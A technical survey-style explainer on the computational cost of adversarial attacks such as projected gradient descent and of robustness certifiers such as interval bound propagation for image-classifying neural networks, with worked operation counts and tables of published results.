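# The computational cost of attacking and certifying deep networks: projected gradient descent, bound propagation and convex relaxations

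## What attacks and certifiers compute, and how their cost is counted

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. A network is robust at a given input if no alteration up to a stated size causes a misclassification. An attack searches for an alteration that does. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the network's error, and brings it back whenever it leaves the allowed range. A certifier tries to prove that no such alteration exists, and if the proof fails, the result is inconclusive. Attacks remain practical on large networks. Some certifiers need little more computation than attacks, while others need so much that they do not finish. The faster certifiers often fail to prove robustness even when the network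 is robust at that input.

### The network and its worst-case margin

Most work on certification concerns feed-forward networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs). Such a network takes a vector x of d numbers, for instance the pixels of an image. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. Every layer except the last then applies the ReLU, which replaces negative entries by zero:

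$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}, \qquad h^{(l)} = \max(0, z^{(l)}), \qquad h^{(0)} = x.$$

The final vector, f(x), holds K scores, one per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The depth L is the number of weight matrices, so there are L − 1 hidden layers. The width n is the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

The attacker may replace x by any x′ in a set S around it. Usually S contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε, the perturbation radius. This set is called an ℓ∞ ball. Typical radii are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with brightness between 0 and 1, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A proof covers only the inputs in S. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*,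 point out that specially made glasses have fooled face recognition and that simple rotations fool image classifiers. Neither change fits inside a small ℓ∞ ball.

For an input of class y, the margin over a rival class j is the difference between their scores, and the worst-case margin is its minimum over S:

$$m_j(x') = f_y(x') - f_j(x'), \qquad m_j^{*} = \min_{x' \in S} m_j(x').$$

If all K − 1 worst-case margins are positive, the network is robust at x. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) defines verification as this minimisation problem. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, so most methods compute a bound instead. Certifiers usually subtract row j of the last weight matrix from row y before they begin, so that they can bound the margin directly. Bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting would give a needlessly loose bound, because each score could take its worst value at a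 different input.

### Bounds from below and from above

Training works with a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. The common cross-entropy loss depends only on the margins:

$$\text{loss}(x') = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-m_j(x')}\Bigr).$$

An attack returns one concrete point, $x_{\text{adv}}$, in S. The loss there cannot exceed the maximum over S, so it is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A certifier returns a number $\underline{m}_j$ for each rival class that is guaranteed to be no larger than $m_j^{*}$. Every term in the sum grows as its margin shrinks, so putting these numbers into the formula can only raise the result. The true value therefore lies in between:

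$$\text{loss}(x_{\text{adv}}) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S} \text{loss}(x') \;\le\; \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Bigr).$$

Wong and Kolter proved the right-hand inequality for any loss that rises with the rivals' scores and stays the same when all scores shift by the same constant. The inequality can be loose even when the margins are exact, because different rivals may come closest at different points of S and an attacker has to pick a single point. This looseness affects only the loss, since the verdict on robustness depends on each margin separately.

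Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, tested attacks and certifiers on the same networks. The table gives the percentage of MNIST test images that each method failed to find robust at ε = 0.1, for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. Linear bounds limit each neuron's value with linear functions, while interval bounds give each neuron an independent range.

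| Training method | PGD attack | Exact solver | Linear bounds | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds (Wong and Kolter) | 8.59 | 10.90 | 12.91 | 69.20 |
| Interval bounds | 9.67 | 12.36 | 87.27 | 15.20 |
| PGD attacks | 9.00 | 100.00 | 97.94 | 100.00 |

In the first row, the attack falls 2.3 points short of the solver's figure and linear bounds overshoot it by 2.0, so two methods that need little compute bound the answer closely. Interval bounds on the same network are almost useless. On the network trained with interval bounds, linear bounds do far worse than interval bounds. A certifier's tightness depends heavily on how the network was trained and cannot be predicted from an operation count.

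A failed attack is weak evidence that a network is robust. An attack can also fail because it is too weak, the gradients are masked, or the search is poorly conditioned (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give some reason for optimism about PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist where gradient methods rarely reach.

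### Which bound a defence minimises

Mądry and colleagues stated the aim of robust training as a min-max problem, a form that goes back to Abraham Wald's work in robust optimisation:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Bigl[ \max_{x' \in S} \text{loss}_\theta(x') \Bigr].$$

Here θ denotes all the weights, and the expectation is over the data. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation, while training tries to solve the outer minimisation. A small true inner maximum would guarantee robustness, but nobody can compute it for a large network at every training step, so every practical defence uses a substitute.

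Adversarial training minimises the loss at the point PGD finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that reducing this lower bound does not necessarily reduce the worst-case loss. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound, so when the bound is small, the worst-case loss must be small too. However, a loose upper bound can penalise a network for vulnerabilities it does not have, which reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

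Many recent methods combine the attack's bound with the certifier's. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes a family of losses with a parameter α that moves the loss continuously from the attack's bound at α = 0 to the certifier's bound at α = 1. The simplest is a weighted average of the two. For α between 0 and 1, the loss may be above or below the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. That still requires running a certifier on the trained network.

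The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a certifier proves robust at the stated radius. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training, compared it with accuracy under attack. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a PGD-trained network classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and 72.41% under attack, but its certified accuracy was about zero. A network trained with a mixed loss reached 78.82% on unaltered images, 67.69% under attack and 64.41% certified. The second network's robust accuracy is therefore known to within about three points, while the first's could be anywhere up to 72.41%. The first network's certified accuracy was estimated from only ten test images, and the certifier's failure to prove any of them robust within 1,000 seconds each is not evidence that the network is fragile.

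### Soundness, completeness and unstable neurons

A certifier is sound if every input it declares robust is robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A method must be sound to count as a certifier, but most certifiers are incomplete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses a slightly weaker definition of completeness, which requires only that the algorithm recognise every robust input. Under that definition, an attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, even though it is unsound.

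A complete certifier is guaranteed to decide whether each image is robust only if it has unlimited time. In the last row of the table above, linear bounds prove about 2% of the images robust, yet the exact solver's column lists all of them as failures. A complete certifier that finished on the same images would do at least as well as an incomplete one, so most likely the solver ran out of time or the two columns cover different samples.

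The guarantees and costs of standard certifiers refer to a network that computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks round, so a certifier that is sound for the exact network may be unsound for the deployed one. In single precision, for example, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 instead of 1, and changing the order of the operations can change the result. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that such details of the deployment environment trigger, and misled every verifier they tested.

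Exact answers take a lot of computation because of the ReLU. Suppose a certifier has established that a neuron's value before the ReLU stays between l and u, its intermediate bounds, for every allowed input. If l is at least zero, the ReLU passes the value through unchanged, and if u is at most zero, the output is always zero. In both cases the neuron is stable and acts as a linear function, so the certifier can handle it without error. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and the certifier must either approximate it or split the problem into an active and an inactive case. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that with U unstable neurons the worst-case search grows as 2 to the power U, so stabilising ten neurons cuts it about a thousandfold.

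The number of neurons counted as unstable depends on the bounds as well as the network, because loose intermediate bounds can include neurons that never switch. Mao and colleagues instead recorded which neurons switched under 50 random perturbations, which can only undercount. On certifiably trained networks, their estimate was very close to the upper limit from interval bounds. The training method and the radius also greatly affect how many neurons are stable. In one CIFAR-10 network from *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024), three existing training methods left between 42% and 53% of neurons stable at the smallest radius tested and about 1% or less at the largest. Training that rewards consistent neuron behavior kept 44% stable at the largest radius.

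### The forward pass as a unit of cost

One ordinary evaluation of the network on one input is a forward pass. Multiplying an n × n matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications and about as many additions, which engineers count together as n² multiply-adds. Adding the vector b and applying the ReLU take only about n operations each, so the matrices dominate:

$$\text{forward pass} = dn + (L-2)n^2 + nK \;\approx\; Ln^2.$$

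Consider a network with 1,000 inputs, nine hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and 10 outputs, so that d = n = 1,000, K = 10 and L = 10. The first matrix takes 1 million multiply-adds, the eight matrices between hidden layers take 8 million, and the last takes 10,000, for a total of 9.01 million. If only 90 of the 9,000 hidden neurons were unstable, there would be up to 2⁹⁰ cases, or about 10²⁷.

Doubling the width makes each matrix between hidden layers four times as large. The total roughly quadruples, to 36.02 million if the input doubles as well and 34.02 million if it stays at 1,000. Doubling the depth to 20 adds ten matrices of the original size and roughly doubles the total, to 19.01 million.

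Big-O notation records this kind of growth. A cost is O(Ln²) if it stays below some fixed constant times Ln² for all sufficiently large networks. The notation separates methods that scale differently, but it omits the constant, which can be large. Liu and colleagues list PGD as O(Ln²), the same as a single forward pass, reasoning that the number of steps is typically far smaller than n or d. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their networks with 200 steps, a factor that would be significant for a network of width 1,000.

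The count also leaves out memory. Besides the weights, a forward pass through the example network needs to keep only one layer of 1,000 values at a time, whereas a method that tracks how every neuron in one layer depends on every neuron in another needs a table of a million coefficients for each input. The count does not reflect parallel hardware either. A graphics processor performs thousands of multiplications at once, so two methods with equal counts can differ widely in running time if one suits the processor better. Convolutional layers, for example, slide a small grid of weights across an image. Their full weight matrices consist mostly of zeros, so n² overstates the number of multiplications in a forward pass. But Zhang and colleagues found no efficient graphics-processor operation for multiplying two such layers together, as some certifiers must. Existing programs either unfold the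 layers into full matrices or use sparse ones, and both approaches run poorly.

### One bound, one training run, one deployed input

A bound that is too slow to compute throughout training can still be practical at deployment, where it is computed far less often. Suppose a method takes c forward passes per input. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so training for 100 epochs calls the method 6 million times. For the example network, that is 5.4 × 10¹³ multiply-adds at c = 1 and 5.4 × 10¹⁶ at c = 1,000, before counting the weight updates. Measuring certified accuracy on the 10,000 test images takes 600 times fewer calls. Certifying one input at deployment takes a single call, which at c = 1,000 is about 9 billion multiply-adds, a small job for a modern graphics processor.

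Complete certifiers are at the other extreme. At the limit of 1,000 seconds per image that Mao and colleagues set, a test set of 10,000 images could occupy one machine for 116 days, and 6 million calls during training would take about 190 years. Even verifying the test set would take too long to do repeatedly. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compare many training configurations for each method. They judge complete verification of every configuration computationally infeasible, so they guide the search with an incomplete certifier that needs little compute.

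A deployed input also comes without a label, so Wong and Kolter use the predicted class in place of the correct one. If the certificate holds, every input within ε receives the same prediction, although that prediction may be wrong. These inputs include the original if an attacker has already altered it by at most ε, so such an attack cannot have changed the prediction.

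## The cost of projected gradient descent

Each PGD step runs one forward pass to evaluate the network and one backward pass to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Together these take about as much computation as two forward passes, so an attack of h steps on a network with L layers of width n takes O(hLn²) operations. For fixed h, this grows with width and depth at the same rate as a single forward pass.

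### One step of the attack

In the usual version, which De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe, the attack starts at a random point of S and repeats four operations:

1. Run a forward pass at the current point, compute the loss, and record which ReLUs are active.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is one number per pixel.
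3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount η in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into S by clipping each pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.

In one line, with Π denoting the projection:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_S\Bigl(x^{(t)} + \eta \,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x^{(t)})\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Only the sign of the gradient matters because the ℓ∞ ball lets every pixel move by the same amount, independently of the others. If the loss were linear, the best attack would move each pixel as far as allowed in the direction that increases the loss. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, set the step size η to 2ε/h, so that h steps are just enough to move a pixel across its full range.

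The gradient comes from the chain rule. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the K scores, and let D⁽ˡ⁾ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron in layer l and a 0 for each inactive one. Then

$$\nabla_x \text{loss} = W^{(1)\top} D^{(1)} W^{(2)\top} D^{(2)} \cdots D^{(L-1)} W^{(L)\top} g.$$

The number of multiply-adds depends on the order of multiplication. Starting from the right, every product is a matrix times a vector, and the total is nK + (L − 2)n² + dn, the same as for a forward pass. Starting from the left, each product is a matrix times a matrix. In the example network with d = n = 1,000 and L = 10, the eight products with the square matrices would then take 8 billion multiply-adds, compared with 9.01 million for the whole calculation from the right. An attack can start from the right because it requires the derivative of a single number, the loss. Computing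 linear bounds requires multiplying matrices because there are coefficients for every neuron in a layer.

The sign and the projection take only O(d) operations. Memory use hardly grows either, since the attack must store which of the 9,000 hidden neurons were active in the current step and can then discard that record.

### Steps, restarts and targets

Twenty steps on the example network cost 40 forward passes, or 360 million multiply-adds, plus one more forward pass to classify the final point. Evaluators often repeat the attack from R random starting points, in case some starts lead to poor local maxima. They may also run a separate attack against each of the K − 1 rival classes, which minimises one margin at a time instead of raising the overall loss. The gradients differ from one target to the next, so the attacks soon follow different paths and share almost no work. The full cost is

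$$2hR(K-1) \text{ forward passes} \;\approx\; 2hR(K-1)Ln^2.$$

With 20 steps, ten restarts and nine rival classes, this comes to 3,600 forward passes, or 32 billion multiply-adds per image. With 1,000 classes, the total would be 111 times as large. An evaluator can stop as soon as one run succeeds, but images on which every run fails require the full computation. Restarts and targets can run in parallel on a graphics processor, but the steps within a run must be done in sequence.

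Liu and colleagues leave h out of the cost of PGD. Big-O notation allows this for any h that stays fixed as the network grows, so the omission doesn't depend on their assumption that h is far smaller than both d and n. That assumption makes hLn² small next to the L²n³ of linear bounds. For 20 steps on the example network, hLn² is 0.2% of L²n³. Liu and colleagues combine PGD with linear bounds during training, so they can reasonably ignore the cost of the attack there.

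The same simplification is misleading when the alternative also takes little computation. Their list gives interval bounds the same O(Ln²) as PGD, yet interval bounds take about two forward passes and a 20-step attack takes 40. Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2021) count the passes instead in *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp*. They estimate that training with interval bounds takes three times as much computation as ordinary training, and note that adversarial training usually needs far more than two attack steps.

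The assumption also fails on some of the networks in this literature. Croce and colleagues evaluated all their networks with 40 PGD steps. For a network with 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden neurons, 40 is about 5% of the smaller dimension, so the assumption holds. But their ten-layer network has layers of 86 neurons, and the convolutional network that Liu and colleagues tested has a hidden layer of 100. Forty is not far smaller than either width, and 200 steps would exceed both.

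An attack other than projected gradient descent can be both slower and less accurate than a proof. Croce and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful change instead of the worst change within a fixed radius, for 20 rounds of 10,000 iterations. On a traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, the attack took 16,327 seconds. Their own geometric method took 1,701 seconds and found the provably smallest change for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. For 2,330 of those images, the change found by the attack was at least 10% larger than the true minimum. However, they had trained this network to suit their method, which solves only about 1% of the images on an ordinarily trained network.

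### What extra steps find

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) shows how quickly the returns from extra steps diminish. An 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD at ε = 8/255 had an accuracy of 48.35% under a 10-step attack, 46.74% under 20 steps and 46.31% under 50. AutoAttack, a suite of different attacks, lowered it to 44.33%. For a network trained with LIET, one of the benchmark's single-step methods, going from 10 to 50 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, from 56.69% to 55.97%, and AutoAttack lowered it by another six points.

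A stable result as h increases therefore shows only that this search has stopped improving. A different kind of attack can reveal much more with the same compute.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training takes about as much computation per image as three forward passes: one for the forward pass itself, one for the backward pass through the layers, and one for the derivatives with respect to the weights. Adversarial training first runs the attack and then does the same update at the point the attack found, which brings the total to the equivalent of 2h + 3 forward passes per image. The last column of the table gives the total for the example network over 100 epochs of MNIST.

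| Attack steps | Forward passes per image | Relative to ordinary training | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.0 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 5 | 1.7 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 7 | 17 | 5.7 | 9.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 23 | 7.7 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 40 | 83 | 27.7 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |

Madry and colleagues used 7 steps to train on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. The factor h, which the big-O expression omits, therefore accounts for most of the defence's computation, and researchers have worked hard to remove it.

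The simplest way to reduce the cost of projected gradient descent is to take only one step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full ε, to x + ε sign(∇ₓ loss). A later variant starts from a random point in the ε-ball around x and uses a step of 1.25ε. Another variant, N-FGSM, draws its starting noise from a ball that typically has twice the radius and omits the projection, so its training examples can lie outside the ε-ball in which the network is supposed to be robust.

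Free adversarial training (Free-AT) updates the weights and the perturbation from the same backward pass. The backward pass for the weights already computes everything needed for the input gradient except the multiplication by the first weight matrix. Free-AT repeats this joint update several times on the same batch of images, and each repetition takes little more computation than an ordinary training step.

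Pan and Yao ran these methods in one codebase, for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255. They averaged the weights over training for the methods that need less compute, so the comparable PGD run is the one that also uses averaging.

| Training method | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,996 | 1.39 | 37.28 |
| FGSM with random start | 1,902 | 1.39 | 43.09 |
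| Free-AT | 1,979 | 1.40 | 44.34 |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 | 1.39 | 47.77 |
| LIET | 2,605 | 1.40 | 49.99 |
| PGD with averaging | 7,027 | 1.39 | 50.49 |

PGD took 3.5 times as long as FGSM. The ratio expected from the count is 3.4 for seven steps and 4.6 for ten, though work common to all methods, such as loading data and validation, brings measured ratios closer to one. Peak memory is the same, as expected if each step discards its records before the next. LIET came within half a point of PGD in 37% of the time. The random-start variant was erratic, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three runs.

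### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail abruptly. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, describes how, within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD drops to zero while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. It is hard to notice during training because the training loop includes only the attack that the network has learned to resist.

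Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reports an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan then repeated the run, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the cosine between the single-step direction and the PGD direction dropped from 0.82 to zero, so the single step no longer approximated the PGD attack.

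A slightly stronger attack would not have revealed the collapse. Measured accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% after the collapse. Three such steps move a pixel by at most 6/255 from where it starts, less than the radius of 8/255. The number of steps can therefore determine whether an evaluation detects a complete failure, which is another reason not to treat h as a harmless constant.

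There are several explanations for the collapse. A single gradient step finds a near-worst input only if the loss is close to linear across the ball, and De Palma and colleagues cite strong links between the breakdown of this linearity and catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, with the single-step perturbation acting as the trigger. Pan found that moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so minimising the training loss would do little to reverse the collapse. These accounts are compatible, since a network that recognises the perturbation would have a low training loss whether or not it was robust.

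Pan replaces the weights with their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs of the underlying single-step method collapsed without this rule, and none of four collapsed with it. With the rule, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, level with PGD training. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD training. However, Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. In one run, raising it from eight points to ten delayed the reset by an epoch, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. The rule does not work for plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts along with the weights.

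De Palma and colleagues found that adding a term based on interval bounds, which are used in certification, to single-step training could also prevent the collapse. They devised a simpler penalty with a similar effect that requires one network evaluation. In their experiments, networks trained with more PGD steps had smaller interval bounds, even though the training did not optimize for them. On shallower networks and at large radii, training on interval bounds alone gave better accuracy under attack than 10-step PGD training.

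### Larger datasets and training budgets

Results from CIFAR-10 do not carry over reliably even to slightly harder problems. NuAT, a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it reached 10.20%, while PGD with averaging reached 19.77%. Pan traced this failure to the strength of the penalty. With a weaker penalty, a related method reached 20.47%, slightly better than PGD. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, compared with 26.90% for PGD, with roughly half the computation. Savings are therefore possible on harder datasets, but only after new tuning, which takes computation that measurements of a single run do not include.

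The most robust published models use far more computation. Pan and Yao report that leading entries on the public leaderboard are trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. One pass over 100 million images requires as many attacks as 2,000 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and with ten-step attacks each image takes as much computation as 23 forward passes. These entries also differ in architecture and training schedule, so one cannot tell from their scores how much the extra attack computation improved robustness. Pan and Yao add that such large synthetic sets may blur the line between training and test data and inflate the scores. Their benchmark controls for these factors by fixing an 18-layer network and forbidding extra data, so it cannot show whether single-step training remains stable, or performs as well as PGD, at the leaderboard's scale.

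### What the attack leaves unproved

Liu and colleagues tested a PGD-trained convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. It misclassified 27.04% of the unaltered test images and 48.53% under PGD attack. Linear bounds left 85.36% uncertified. The difference between the last two figures, 36.83% of the test images, is the share that the network classified correctly even under attack but that linear bounds failed to prove robust. More PGD steps might break some of these images but could not prove any of them robust.

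The gap is much smaller, at 7 points, for a network trained on linear bounds. The attack found errors on 46.60% of images, and linear bounds failed to certify 53.81%. The two networks look about equally robust under attack. The second has a far better guarantee, but it misclassifies 39.27% of unaltered images, 12 points more than the first.

Liu and colleagues also list an "exact" error of 88.50% for the PGD-trained network, from a mixed-integer solver. Like the solver's figure for the PGD-trained MNIST network, it is higher than the figure from linear bounds, so it cannot be exact for the same images. It very probably comes from Croce and colleagues, who report 88.5% for a network with the same architecture, radius and clean error (27.04%). The solver figures also match for three other CIFAR-10 networks, which Liu and colleagues say they downloaded from Croce and colleagues.

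In the earlier paper, 88.5% is explicitly an upper bound. Croce and colleagues used the first 1,000 test images, stopped the solver after 120 seconds per image, and counted every image without a proof as a possible error. Time-outs make the figure inexact, but they don't explain why it is higher than the figure for linear bounds. Because Croce and colleagues accepted a proof from either the solver or linear bounds, their combined figure could not be worse than that of the same linear bounds alone on the same images. The different set of images is a more likely reason, but it may not explain the whole gap, which is three points. A random sample of 1,000 would usually fall within about two points of the full test set. Small differences between the two teams' linear certifiers could account for the rest.

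Croce and colleagues also combine PGD, a second attack and the counterexamples that the solver found to give a lower bound of 52.5% on the error for those 1,000 images. The exact error could therefore be anywhere from 52.5% to 88.5%.

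## Interval bound propagation and its two forward passes

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time, with about as much computation as two forward passes. The bounds are usually too loose to prove anything about ordinary networks, but most of the strongest certified networks are trained using them.

### The rule for each layer

Suppose every entry of a layer's input h lies between known limits l and u. Let c = (l + u)/2 be the centre of these intervals and r = (u − l)/2 their radius. At the first layer, the centre is the image x and every radius is ε.

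An affine layer computes Wh + b. If h differs from c by t, with each |t_j| at most r_j, output neuron i equals its value at the centre plus the sum of W_ij t_j over j. That sum is largest when every t_j has size r_j and the same sign as W_ij, which makes it Σ|W_ij| r_j. Reversing all the signs gives the smallest value. Writing |W| for the matrix of absolute values, the new centre and radius are therefore

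$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r.$$

The new limits are c′ − r′ and c′ + r′. The ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to these limits gives the limits of its output, max(0, c′ − r′) and max(0, c′ + r′). Their midpoint and half the distance between them are the centre and radius for the next layer.

Mao and colleagues give a small example, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU's output between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 2, which proves that y is never negative.

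Each layer needs one product with W and one with |W|, each the same size as the product in an ordinary forward pass. For the example network with 1,000 neurons per layer and L = 10, the total is 18.02 million multiply-adds. Some descriptions instead split W into its positive and negative parts and update the two limits separately. This gives the same bounds, but a program that stores both parts as full matrices needs four products per layer.

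The input dimension affects the amount of computation only through the first weight matrix, as in an ordinary forward pass. The number of classes also has little effect, because after subtracting the rows of the last weight matrix, a single run bounds all K − 1 margins, whereas a targeted attack needs a separate run for each rival class. IBP also uses little memory, since it stores two numbers per neuron for one layer at a time. In training, the backward pass goes through both products, so Mao and colleagues count an IBP step as two ordinary training steps.

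### How the intervals widen

For a single affine layer, the limits are exact because some point in the box reaches each of them. They may not be exact over several layers, because IBP treats the neurons in a layer as if they could vary independently. Suppose two hidden neurons both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but IBP gives limits of −1 and 1. IBP gives exact limits for a network that computes the same function with all its weights set to zero, so its tightness depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself.

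For two affine layers with no ReLU between them, the exact output radius is |W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾| r, while IBP gives |W⁽²⁾||W⁽¹⁾| r. Each entry of W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾ is a sum of n terms with mixed signs, which largely cancel, whereas the terms in |W⁽²⁾||W⁽¹⁾| are all nonnegative and cannot cancel. For independent, normally distributed weights, the IBP radius is too large by a factor of about √(2n/π), or 25 when n = 1,000.

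Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), calculated how fast the intervals widen in a network with random weights distributed symmetrically around zero. Let Δ be the width of a neuron's interval before the ReLU. By symmetry, an interval from l to u is as likely as one from −u to −l, and after the ReLU the widths of these two add up to u − l. On average, then, the ReLU halves the width. The next affine layer multiplies it by n times the average absolute weight:

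$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta_{\text{next}}) = \frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W| \cdot \mathbb{E}(\Delta).$$

Earlier certified training often initialised weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which makes the factor n E|W|/2 equal to √n/4. Shi and colleagues report a factor of 45.25 for one layer with 32,768 inputs. In the example network the factor is 7.9, so the intervals widen by a factor of 15 million over the eight matrices between hidden layers. Doubling the network's width multiplies that total by 16, while doubling its depth to 20 instead raises the total to about 10¹⁶.

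They fix this by drawing the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, which makes the factor exactly 1 for any width.

The new initialisation prevents an enormous initial loss, which would make the first training steps erratic. It does not make the bounds tighter relative to the network's scores. If the biases are zero, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant scales later values and intervals equally. At n = 1,000, the new initialisation shrinks ordinary values about 18-fold per layer. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to a standard mean and variance, can partly undo the initialisation's effect. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this but report that some of the benefit remains.

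### Training on intervals

IBP training puts the lower bounds on the margins into the cross-entropy loss. Zhang and colleagues report that training on this loss alone frequently diverges. The usual precaution, which Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2018, is to raise ε gradually from zero and mix in the ordinary loss. This warm-up can be long. Shi and colleagues cite a method that used it for 900 of its 2,000 epochs.

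Shi and colleagues also found that training on interval bounds tends to switch neurons off, because a neuron that is inactive throughout the box has an output interval of width zero. If too many are off, the network has less capacity to classify. They added batch normalisation to every layer, which centres the values around zero, and during warm-up they penalised both wide intervals and an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. With these changes and the new initialisation, 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 gave a certified accuracy of 34.97% at ε = 8/255. This beat earlier results on the same architecture with between a twentieth and a sixtieth of the total training computation.

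Inactive neurons do not always reduce accuracy, however. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with two newer methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, had fewer active neurons than those trained with plain IBP, but higher certified accuracy and higher accuracy on unaltered images.

Because the error in interval bounds grows exponentially with depth, researchers have recommended making networks wider instead of deeper. Kaulen and colleagues compared networks of five, seven and nine layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and found that a widened seven-layer network gave very strong results, though some standard five- and seven-layer networks were also among the best. They limited verification to 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks. The √n calculation applies to random weights, and training can arrange the weights so that the intervals widen much less, so the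 calculation is consistent with the benefit of width.

### Why a loose bound trains well

Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks with IBP, then certified them with IBP, CROWN and the convex adversarial polytope. The last two use linear bounds, which are usually much tighter than intervals. The table gives the verified error, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Intervals | CROWN | Convex adversarial polytope |
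|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83 | 7.05 | 8.90 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37 | 24.17 | 45.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68 | 65.26 | 97.77 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76 | 99.57 | 99.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75 | 60.83 | 62.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34 | 82.68 | 91.44 |

All three certifiers are sound, so no attack within a radius of 0.3 can cause errors on more than 10.68% of the MNIST images. The polytope certifier's bound of 97.77% is therefore at least 87 percentage points too high.

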